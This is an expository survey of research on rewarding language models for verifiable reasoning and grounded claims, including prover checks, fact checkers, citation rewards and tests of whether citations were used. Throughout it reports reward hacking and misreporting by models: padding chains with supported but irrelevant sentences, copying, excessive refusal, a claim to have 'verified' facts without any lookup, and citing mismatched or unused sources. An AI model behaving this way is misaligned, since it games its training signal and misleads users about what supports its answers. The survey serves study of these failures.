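In formal logic, a program can also check the step from the facts to the conclusion. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles that give a set of premises and ask whether a statement is true. When only the final answer was rewarded, the model often got it right by using common sense instead of logic. In one case, the facts were that a man named Alvaro faced adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing his goals. The model concluded that he had overcome the challenge, which didn't follow from the premises.

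Their method has the model reason in ordinary language and then write a summary in formal logic. Each step in the summary gives one conclusion and lists up to four premises or earlier steps it depends on. A theorem prover tests whether each conclusion follows. The model gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but a step fails, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format. The last step has to state the answer, so a summary that passes is a complete proof. Adding true but useless steps can't raise the score.

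A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated whether the reasoning was valid. "Sound" in the table means that the answer was right and the reasoning valid.

| Test | Right answers, outcome reward | Right answers, prover reward | Sound, outcome reward | Sound, prover reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard logic puzzles | 91.3% | 93.0% | 22.0% | 76.1% |
| Extra-hard logic puzzles | 87.0% | 91.9% | 11.9% | 56.1% |
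| Eight people who always lie or always tell the truth | 94.3% | 97.4% | 47.9% | 80.9% |

Reasoning improved much more than accuracy, and the reward targets exactly what the judge measured. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt format, which asked the prover-trained model, but not the outcome-trained one, for small steps and the name of each logical rule. Chen, Zhou and Zhang didn't test this format with outcome reward alone, so we can't separate its effect from that of the prover reward.

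The prover also tests only the summary, and the researchers acknowledge that a valid summary may not cover all the reasoning before it. They checked ten outputs from each model by hand and found invalid deductions in eight from the outcome-trained model and five from the model trained with the prover.

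## Claims checked against documents

A theorem prover can test an inference only once the model has written it in formal logic. Most factual questions don't come with formal statements, but many come with ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles or news reports. A checker can test whether that text supports what the model wrote.

### Testing whether a passage supports a sentence

The checker is usually a second language model that reads a passage and a sentence together. For example, a passage that gives the Columbia's average flow at The Dalles as 189,000 cubic feet per second entails "More than 150,000 cubic feet per second flow past The Dalles", contradicts "The flow at The Dalles is 257,200", and is neutral on "The Dalles is far from the sea". Some checkers report only a probability that the passage supports the sentence, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the sentence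 passes.

This is more flexible than a look-up because the first sentence follows from the passage without appearing in it. The same checker could approve a simple inference, such as which of two people was born first, if the passage gives both birth dates. But it checks each sentence separately, so it can't detect whether a sentence helps answer the question.

These checkers also make mistakes. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) had students label the sentences in 200 responses and compared their labels with those from Vectara's checker, HHEM-2.1. The checker's precision was 86% and its recall 83%, so about one in seven of its detections was wrong and it missed about one in six of the sentences it should have detected.

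### FSPO

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), which also appeared as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, begins with 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. The most common cause of R1's wrong answers was an error in the intermediate reasoning. In the next most common case, R1 reasoned correctly but then gave a wrong answer, which checking facts would not prevent.

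Li and Ng's method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), adds the average of its sentence scores (+1, 0 or −1) to the answer reward and flips the sign of advantages that conflict with those scores. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on about 8,500 mathematics problems that used only the answer reward. The checker had access to the Wikipedia passages, but the model's prompt contained only the question, so the model had to recall the facts.

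The table shows results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. In HaluEval-QA, the model has to pick the correct answer from two candidates, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | Untrained | FSPO |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0% | 83.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 35.7% | 75.5% |

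Most of the training problems involved no claim checks, so these gains don't show how much the checks contributed. The fairer comparison is with ordinary GRPO on the same data. FSPO stayed ahead of it throughout training on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, but Li and Ng report this only as curves. HaluEval-QA accuracy improved with up to 2,000 document questions but was mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000, and using 8,000 also lowered accuracy in mathematics.

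Li and Ng also argue that sentence scores can help a model that is confidently wrong. Under outcome reward, such a model gets zero every time and has nothing to learn from. Sentence scores provide a signal only if the model's wrong responses differ in how many supported sentences they contain. Otherwise, every advantage is still zero, and flipping its sign has no effect.

### KnowRL and the reward for refusing

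Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also had models answer from memory. They took questions from three public collections and matched the people, places and works in them to Wikipedia articles. During training, GPT-4o-mini split each chain of thought into single facts and checked them against the most relevant text. The total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{fact}}$$

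where *r*_fact is the share of facts that the text supports, or 0 if the chain contains none. The format term is +1 or −1. The answer term is +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal such as "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer.

These rewards strongly favour refusing. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess scores 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 on average, which exceeds the +1 for refusing only when *p* is above two thirds. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right on only 2.1% of the questions it tried, so it would score higher by refusing nearly all of them.

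After training, the model's wrong answers on 300 SimpleQA questions fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. It answered five questions correctly both before and after. A model that refuses instead of inventing an answer is more useful, but this one didn't get better at finding the answer. A 14-billion-parameter model did improve slightly, from 11 right answers to 16.

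Ren and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with different parts of the reward. The first three columns show its results on SimpleQA, and the last shows its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All the rewards include the format term.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Refused | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 2.0% | 74.0% | 24.0% | 39.4% |
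| Facts | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% | 47.5% |
| Answer | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| Facts and answer | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% | 36.9% |
| Facts and answer, −1 for refusing | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% | 34.9% |

Rewarding facts but not answers increased wrong answers. Adding the fact reward to the answer reward reduced wrong answers by only 3 points on SimpleQA, and on a Chinese version of the test it raised them from 41.0% to 58.3%, though right answers also rose. Most of the reduction in errors therefore came from rewarding the model for refusing. When refusals received the same penalty as wrong answers, the benefit disappeared, because guessing could then never score worse than refusing.

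The GPQA result in the second row looks like anchoring, since checking encyclopedic facts raised science accuracy by 8 points. But the effect reversed when the answer was also rewarded, with accuracy falling from 38.9% to 36.9%. These are single runs, so neither difference is strong evidence.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce KnowRL in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and found that the model could learn to refuse too much. Training collapsed into refusals whenever they used the learning rate in the published code or skipped an initial stage of training on examples. The model that Ren and colleagues released also refused most SimpleQA questions, but its score rose because the metric excludes refusals.

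### How FaithRL works

Nie and colleagues gave their models a passage along with each question, so the models could take facts from the passage instead of recalling them. They used small reasoning models, which often misread the text they are given. When they tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions about news articles, the article supported 67% of its answers, but supported every sentence in only 6% of its chains of thought. Some of the unsupported sentences were unimportant, so the researchers also identified the sentences that most affected the answer, by removing sentences and measuring how much less predictable the later text became. The article supported all of these key sentences in 39% of the chains.

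Their method, Faithfulness-Aware Step-Level Reinforcement Learning (FaithRL), uses HHEM-2.1 to score each sentence +1 if the passage supports it and −1 otherwise, even if the passage doesn't contradict it. These scores apply only when the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, every word in the chain gets −1, including those in true statements. FSPO, by contrast, encourages true sentences even in wrong answers.

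FaithRL also restarts faulty chains. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the program keeps everything before it, deletes the rest, and has the model continue again from that point. It then trains on both versions. If *R* is the reward for the original and *R*′ the reward for the new version, their shared opening gets the average, and the two endings get that average plus or minus half the difference:

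$$\frac{R + R'}{2} \pm \frac{R' - R}{2}$$

For instance, if the original ending gets −1 and the new one gets +1, the shared opening gets 0. Training then penalizes or rewards only the text after the restart, which includes the unsupported sentence or its replacement. Ordinary GRPO compares responses that may differ from the first word, so it indicates much less precisely where a chain went wrong.

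Training starts with eight responses per question and adds one for each, for a total of 16. The added response is a restarted version of the original if the original has an unsupported sentence, and a fresh response otherwise. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the restarted version received a higher reward than the original 83% of the time.

### Padding during training

Nie and colleagues report that sentence rewards led the models to write correct steps that added no information. In one example they print, the 1.5-billion-parameter model is asked whether *Wild City* or *Codine* has the director who was born earlier. The passages give the birth dates of both directors, Ringo Lam (1955) and Henri Colpi (1921), so the model only has to match each director to a film and compare the years.

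The chain runs to about 900 words but never compares the two dates that decide the question. It names the two films' directors seven times, with repeated claims that this information "aligns with" the context. It gives both dates once, in the same sentence, but describes Colpi's lifespan as the period when he was "active". Then it goes back to the films' release dates and prizes.

A model choosing between two films can be right half the time by guessing. When it guesses right, FaithRL gives +1 to each sentence supported by the documents, even if the sentence is padding, so training reinforces padding.

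FaithRL has two penalties for this. The first, which the paper calls an information gain penalty, uses a small model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program finds the most similar earlier sentence in the chain. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the passage supports the new sentence, the program treats it as a repeat and reduces its reward:

$$r = \max(0,\; 1 - 0.2L)$$

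*L* is the number of times the chain has returned to that earlier sentence. The first repeat earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. An earlier design counted every similar sentence in the chain. It gave harsher penalties in 71% of the long chains that triggered it, and the newer rule performed better.

The second penalty is for repeated wording. It depends on the share of short word sequences in the chain that are repeats. If only 150 of 200 sequences are different, the share is 25%. When the share is above a set threshold, every sentence loses reward in proportion to it. This is meant to stop small models from writing the same phrase over and over, as they sometimes do.

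### What each part contributes

Nie and colleagues removed one part at a time and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the table, answer support is the percentage of answers that the passage supports, according to a judge model. Accuracy is an F1 score for how closely the answer matches the reference. Both are averages over five question sets and, for the trained models, five runs. The table includes FSPO, which the researchers retrained with the passage in the prompt.

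| Training | Answer support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FaithRL, full method | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Without the information penalty | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 74.1 | 54.7 |
| Without restarting | 67.2 | 54.3 |
| FSPO | 69.5 | 54.2 |
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| Untrained | 66.2 | 44.9 |

Padding does occur, but the information penalty had only a small measured effect. Removing it lowered answer support by 1.9 points and accuracy by 1.2 points, when results typically varied by about 1 point between runs. On two of the five sets of questions, one of the two scores was slightly higher without the penalty. The similarity test triggered fairly rarely, at rates of 10% to 16% across the three models. Either most of the padding did little harm to the answers, or the penalty missed much of it. The simpler repetition penalty made a much larger difference, especially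 to accuracy.

Sentence rewards without restarting raised accuracy by more than 9 points but barely changed answer support. FSPO shows the same pattern, so this is less likely to be an accident of one run. The result is surprising because the reward was for supported sentences. The model may have learned to write more supported sentences without relying on them for its answer, as in the film example. Restarting would help with that because it directly compares what follows a supported opening when the next step is wrong and when it is right.

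The result for outcome reward is also odd, because rewarding right answers made more answers agree with the passage but lowered accuracy by 6 points. F1 measures word overlap, so wordier answers could lower the score even when they are right. The study's two Qwen3 models did not show this pattern. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, outcome reward raised accuracy slightly, from 69.3 to 69.9, but cut answer support from 90.1 to 81.8. FaithRL brought the same model to 73.7 for accuracy and 91.5 for support.

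*GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark for whether each reasoning step agrees with its source. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on its answers raised its accuracy but lowered step support from 67.7 to 63.6, as scored by one judge model. Scores from a second judge model fell by a similar amount. Adding a reward for supported steps improved both accuracy and step support, including in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

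FaithRL made the reasoning itself better supported. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in chains with right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Among key sentences, the ones that most affect the answer, it fell from 19.3% to 5.0%. The key-sentence figure is better evidence than the overall share because padding can't dilute the errors it counts.

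Some evidence suggests that the benefit also carried over to other kinds of reasoning. FaithRL trained only on document questions, yet the same model's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 85.8% on school mathematics and from 71.8% to 78.4% on harder problems. Outcome reward raised accuracy to 79.2% on school mathematics and left it at 71.8% on the harder problems. But FaithRL also shortened the model's reasoning, to about a third as many tokens per sample during training as under outcome reward. If the mathematics tests limited response length, some of the gain could come from finishing more solutions rather than making better inferences.

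### Accuracy, detail and relevance

Padding takes a different form in long answers, where there is no reference answer to keep the model on the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, deals with questions such as "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" A reward for accuracy alone has two obvious shortcuts. The model can write less, since stating one fact correctly is much easier than stating 50, or it can write about something it knows better, as in the answer that turned from Leon Wildes to immigration law. To block both, the reward has three parts:

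$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

As before, *F* counts the supported claims and *T* counts all the claims. The bracket is 1 if a judge model prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

The middle term rewards detail, but each extra fact adds less than the one before. With λ = 0.01, going from 20 supported facts to 40 adds about 0.007 to the reward. With λ = 0.1, it adds 0.067, two thirds of the 0.1 the model gets for writing a better answer. The table shows how this changed the results for an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred its answers to the original model's.

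| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Training on fixed pairs of answers | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Accuracy and relevance (λ = 0) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three parts, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three parts, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second row shows the result of training on pairs of the model's own answers, chosen beforehand so that one was more accurate than the other. This method matched the later ones on accuracy, but the judge usually preferred the original model's answers. With λ = 0.1, the model wrote nearly twice as many supported claims as the original, but the judge again preferred the original's answers. The paper's main model was therefore trained with λ = 0, which removes the reward for detail. It still gave more detail than the original, partly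 because the accuracy term itself favours longer answers.

The hospital example shows a drawback of checking only the final answer. The trained model left out several details that the original model had invented, such as the number of emergency visits. But it also wrote in its chain of thought that the hospital's address should be right "as I've verified it before", although it had no way to look anything up. The reward doesn't discourage such statements, and a reader could easily mistake them for real checks.

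Amatya and colleagues trained their own version for a tenth as many steps as the original, updating only a small set of added parameters. The share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. This was too little training to refute the original result. They also trained the same base model with five factuality methods, including this one and KnowRL, and found significant improvement over the base model in only two cases, both with long answers.

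Their relevance results are more informative. Of the biographies written by their version of this model, 36% contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt, even though the reward included the relevance judge. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points across all the methods that gave long answers, so part of the apparent gain in accuracy came from irrelevant claims.

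### Padding in different words

FaithRL's similarity penalty can catch a sentence that repeats an earlier one in slightly different words, but it depends on which earlier sentence is the closest match. If a model keeps rephrasing its latest version of a statement, each new version may be most similar to the one just before it. The count of repeats restarts each time, so every repeat earns 0.8 instead of a reward that falls towards zero.

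A larger gap is that the test detects only repeated facts, not irrelevant ones. The chain about the two films also mentions that Lam studied in Canada, worked with Chow Yun-fat and made films with Jean-Claude Van Damme. Each fact is new to the chain, but none helps decide who was born first. The same is true of a list of different facts about immigration law. A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, and it would start to penalise useful sentences on related subjects, such as those giving the flow of the same river at two different gauges.

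*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what models do when a penalty blocks one form of padding. The researchers rewarded models for the share of sentences in an answer that the supplied passages supported. Copying from the passages is the easiest way to earn this reward. Before training, sentences that a 9-billion-parameter model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied. The researchers trained this model with the plain reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and with a penalty for copying. A sentence counts as empty if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

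| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Plain reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| Drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| Copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Under the plain reward, the model gave very short answers that were mostly copied text. The copying penalty greatly reduced the copying, but the model then refused most questions and filled its answers with empty sentences. The reward rose in every case, while exact match with reference answers fell. The experiment tested final answers rather than chains of thought, where quoting a passage can be a sensible first step. Still, it suggests that a model under a similarity penalty would switch to another kind of easy, supported sentence.

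Pham and colleagues' alternative gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests:

$$r_s = [\text{not copied}] \times [\text{not supported by the question alone}] \times \text{support from the passages}$$

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and the last rises from 0 to 1 with the checker's confidence. The method compares each sentence with every other sentence the model wrote for that question, instead of giving all sentences in an answer the same advantage. A copied or empty sentence therefore always ranks last, and adding more of them doesn't help.

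Across four models and five sets of questions, this training method reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by 46%. Judge models rated the resulting answers about as good as the untrained models' answers and better than those from every other training method in the study.

A sentence can still pass all three tests without being relevant. If the model paraphrases the passage about Lam's studies, the sentence would earn full credit because it isn't copied, the passage supports it, and the question about birth dates doesn't.

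## Citations and quotations

When a model cites a source, a checker can compare the sentence with that source instead of searching for a suitable passage. Even so, a citation can be sound in one respect and worthless in another. Suppose a model writes that the Columbia averages 189,000 cubic feet per second at The Dalles, cites the 1974 tables, and concludes that the Ohio is the larger river. Four questions about this citation have different answers:

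| Question | How to test it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up | Yes |
| Does it support the sentence? | Compare the two texts | Yes |
| Does the sentence support the conclusion? | Judge the argument, or fix in advance how the facts must connect | No, because the gauge misses more than a quarter of the river's final flow |
| Did the model rely on the source? | Change the source and see whether the answer changes | The text alone can't show this |

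A program can easily catch invented sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40–70% of the time. Models that retrieved documents first avoided this problem on the evaluation's medical questions. A valid address can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, so *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) compares every claim with the source cited for it.

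### Quotations a program can verify

An exact quotation makes it easier to judge whether a source supports a claim, because the reader doesn't have to search the whole document. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained to answer with such quotations. It wrote a claim, the title of a document and a passage from that document. The software restricted the passage to text that appeared in the document, so the model could not invent a quotation.

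Human raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and their preferences provided the reward. They rated 80% of GopherCite's answers as high quality on a set of factual questions and 67% on a set that needed longer explanations. When the model skipped the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

GopherCite wrote its claim before its quotation, so it could produce an answer first and then select text to support it. Its sources could also be misleading. Menick and colleagues tested it on questions designed to draw out common misconceptions and found that some of its claims were false even though they had supporting evidence.

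Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, judge source support and truth separately, since a sentence can match an outdated document and be false, or contradict a misleading document and be true. Their annotators labelled 93,322 sentences from answers to queries on a Chinese search engine. One annotator marked whether the supplied documents supported each sentence. Another then decided whether it was true, consulting other sources where necessary, and wrote a short reason.

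The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to make the same two decisions in the same order, with a reasoning step between them. Its F1 score for finding false sentences was 0.338, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.345. A judge trained only on the truth labels scored 0.319. Judging support first seems to help a little, but all these judges were poor at finding false sentences, since a perfect score is 1.

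The paper's main example also shows how easy it is to confuse the two decisions. A document says that the novel *1984* came out in 1949, and a model asked when George Orwell wrote it answers 1949. Ma and colleagues give the right answer as 1948 and attribute the error to the model relying too much on a correct but misleading source. But the document says when the novel was published, not when Orwell wrote it, so a strict check of whether the source supports the answer would already reject it.

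When Ma and colleagues used their judge to train another model, they combined it with a second judge that rewarded useful answers. On 94 difficult questions, 59 answers contained no false sentences when both judges were used, compared with 53 when the usefulness judge was used alone. On 100 questions from a public collection, the figures were 86 and 76. No run rewarded source support alone, so it is unclear how much the separate judgement of truth contributed.

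### Checked quotations and unchecked arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested how verified quotations affect a judge who can't read the source. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a story, and a program marked their quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly. The program did not check whether a quotation was representative or whether the argument built on it made sense.

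Model judges chose the right answer 48% of the time without help and 76% of the time after reading a debate. For human judges, accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. Selecting more persuasive arguments for both sides also made the judges more accurate, so in this setting the pressure to persuade did not favour the wrong answer.

The quotations don't fully explain the result, because the judges also read arguments from both sides. In another condition, when a single model argued for one assigned answer with the same quotation checker but no opponent, judges did worse. An opponent can quote the lines that the other side left out, which a program that only matches text can't do. A model can therefore still report a text very selectively even when all its quotations are verified.

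*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) again found that debate helped when the judge could not read the source text, but it did not consistently beat answering without debate when the judge had all the information. Exact matching of quotations avoids the wrongly rejected claims that misled the larger judge in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, though a genuine, irrelevant quotation could still win a judge's trust.

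### Rewarding a chain of evidence

A reward can require the cited facts to lead to the answer if the developer knows in advance how they should connect. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this for search agents, which look up and open web pages before answering. Each training question describes a chain of unnamed people, places and things that the agent has to identify to reach the answer. In the paper's method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), a language model first splits each question into single facts, with a placeholder for every unnamed item. This list stays fixed during training, so an agent can't earn reward by adding facts of its own.

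The program then scores a response in three steps:

1. **Names.** A judge model looks for the name that the response gives to each placeholder. Any fact with an unnamed item fails.
2. **Support.** The program collects what the agent saw on the pages it cites, up to a limit of 20 pages. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining fact.
3. **Links.** Starting from the answer, the program moves to every supported fact that mentions it, then to the other items in those facts, and so on. Facts that it can't reach earn nothing.

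The reward is the number of facts that pass all three steps, divided by the number on the list.

One of the paper's questions is about who took over a scenic road in Ontario in the early 1970s. The table shows a shortened version with five facts and an invented response that includes everything except the bus depot.

| Fact | Names in the response | Supported by a cited page? | Linked to the answer? |
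|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital took over the site of a former religious college in a city | Hotel-Dieu Hospital, Kingston | Yes | No |
| The city's buses connect to an intercity depot | Kingston, depot missing | Not tested | No |
| The depot gives access to a major highway | Depot missing, Highway 401 | Not tested | No |
| A scenic section of the highway became a separate road | Highway 401, Thousand Islands Parkway | Yes | Yes |
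| Oversight of the road passed to the answer | Thousand Islands Parkway, St. Lawrence Parks Commission | Yes | Yes |

The hospital fact is true and well cited, but it gets no credit because only the depot connects Kingston to the highway, and the response never names the depot. The score is therefore 2 out of 5. Naming the Kingston Bus Terminal and citing a page that supports both depot facts would raise the score to 5 out of 5, because the hospital fact would then count too.

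CaRR adds this score to the reward only if the final answer is right:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}}\left(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\frac{r}{r_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *R*_answer is 1 or 0, *r* is the share of facts that passed, and *r*_max is the highest share among the responses to the same question. Zhang and colleagues chose α = 0.3. With that value, the response without the depot gets 0.82 if another response found the whole chain. Without the link step, it would get 0.88. A wrong answer gets 0 no matter how many facts it cites.

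This design largely had the intended effect on the real agents. An agent trained only on its answers answered the road question correctly without ever identifying the city. It briefly considered Ottawa and St Paul, then cited pages about the highway and the parkway. The agent trained with CaRR searched for about twice as many rounds and identified Kingston, the hospital and the depot.

### What the link check contributes

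The next table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent on four sets of difficult search questions.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Reward for the answer only | 28.7% |
| CaRR | 36.6% |
| CaRR without the names step | 34.3% |
| CaRR without the link step | 31.9% |
| CaRR, with credit for facts even when the answer is wrong | 27.1% |

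CaRR beat answer-only training by 8 points, and removing the link step lost more than half of that gain. According to Zhang and colleagues, agents trained without the link step learned to find things that matched single facts but had nothing to do with the answer. The link step, a simple test of structure, reduced this behavior. A 30-billion-parameter agent also gained 6 points over answer-only training.

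The size of the link effect is less certain. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average by 4.2 points, almost as much as removing the link step did. Either the method is sensitive to its settings or results vary by several points between training runs.

The last row supports the earlier argument that claim rewards need to be combined with a reward for the answer. When few responses to a question are right, a wrong response with several good citations can score above the group's average, so training reinforces it. This happens often early in training, when the agent rarely finds the answer.

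It is harder to say whether the agents reasoned better or just searched more thoroughly. Agents trained with CaRR made more searches as training went on, while agents trained only on their answers made fewer. Skill at search questions may be mostly thoroughness. Many facts still remained unconnected. On a set of questions that all the larger agents solved, the lists contained 10.1 facts on average. The CaRR agent supported 6.6 of them and connected 5.2, compared with 5.3 and 4.0 for the agent trained only on answers.

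The link step also tests only whether facts share names, not whether one gives a good reason to believe another. An agent could guess the answer, work backwards to find pages that fit, and earn full reward. One of the paper's own success stories includes such a step. The question describes a spy who revealed his identity to a group of foreign officers, but the agent's source describes a former acquaintance. The agent noticed the mismatch, wrote "but we can cite that", and gave the right answer.

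### Reports without a single answer

CaRR depends on questions with a known answer and a built-in chain of facts. A research report usually has neither, so someone has to decide what it should contain. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) collect the evidence before writing the question. A language model takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and splits it into increasingly narrow questions, keeping only those it can find supporting documents for. Another pass combines some of the results into one research question and a list of criteria for judging a report.

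DeepRubric's lists contain seven criteria on average. About 58% are factual and come with supporting documents. The rest are logical and have no documents. They cover things like whether the report draws a comparison or reaches a conclusion. A judge model scores the report on each criterion from 0 to 4. DeepRubric therefore rewards some of the reasoning that other schemes leave unchecked, but it relies on the judge model's judgement instead of a test.

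Tying the criteria to documents seems to make them better at catching errors. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as names and dates. The original scored higher than the altered version in 93.9% of pairs with criteria built from evidence, and in 86.8% with criteria written from the question and a set of search results. In short training runs on the same questions, the evidence-based criteria also led to a higher average score on three tests of research reports (67.1 compared with 63.3).

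The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.3, about the same as DR Tulu, an earlier model of the same size that took 13 times as much computation to train with reinforcement learning. These comparisons concern where the criteria come from, and they don't show whether the factual criteria improved the reasoning, because the logical criteria rewarded reasoning at the same time.

Half of DeepRubric's reward comes from the criteria and a fifth from a separate citation score. For each sentence with a citation, a judge decides whether the source is relevant and supports the sentence. A sentence without a citation scores 0 if it needed one and full marks if it didn't. The score is also higher for reports that use at least six sources and spread them through the text.

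Some of these rules slightly reward padding. For example, four claims with partial support score 0.67 each. Adding four linking sentences that need no citation raises the average to 0.83, which adds 0.02 to the total reward.

### Testing whether the model used the source

None of these schemes tests whether the model relied on what it cites. Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to test this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. The model used five passages from Wikipedia to answer questions that people had typed into a search engine.

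The researchers then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that did not support the claim. If the model cited that passage for the same phrase, they took this as a sign of post-rationalisation. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

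The paper's summary describes this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised. That figure is how often the model cited a passage containing a planted phrase in the most tempting condition, counting only the 63–70% of cases where the new answer repeated the phrase, so it does not estimate how many citations in ordinary answers are post-rationalised. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it may have cited the altered passage as well as the right one. The experiment tested one model on one set of questions, with no control condition to show how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted phrase.

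Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model and added that control. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so citing the altered passage meant dropping the original source. In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead.

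The control mattered in one version of the test, where the researchers planted the phrase in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited that passage somewhere 79–90% of the time, compared with 100% without the phrase, so planting it made the citation less common. The phrase increased citation only when the researchers looked at the citation for the specific claim, as Wallat and colleagues had done.

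Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding right answers. The table shows how often the planted words caused each agent to cite a passage it had not cited before.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
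| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on answers did not make the citations more dependable. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment could have missed changes smaller than about 7 points, and the agents worked from fixed passages instead of searching as they had in training.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another way to read the results. The planted words appear in the altered passage, so a model that cites that passage may be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

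### Changing the facts

A more direct test is to change a fact in the passages and see which version the model repeats. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced numbers, mostly dates, in every passage that contained them. Given the altered passages, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, so it had used the passages. When asked about the Seljuk Empire, it gave the correct starting date of 1037 but cited passages where that date had been changed to 1866, so it had answered from memory.

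Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. Within one family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. For the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

These rates depend heavily on how believable the false date is. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when the new date was two to five years from the original and 17.6% when it was more than a century away. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage carefully. An early version of the test also left the original dates in passage titles, and correcting the titles cut the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

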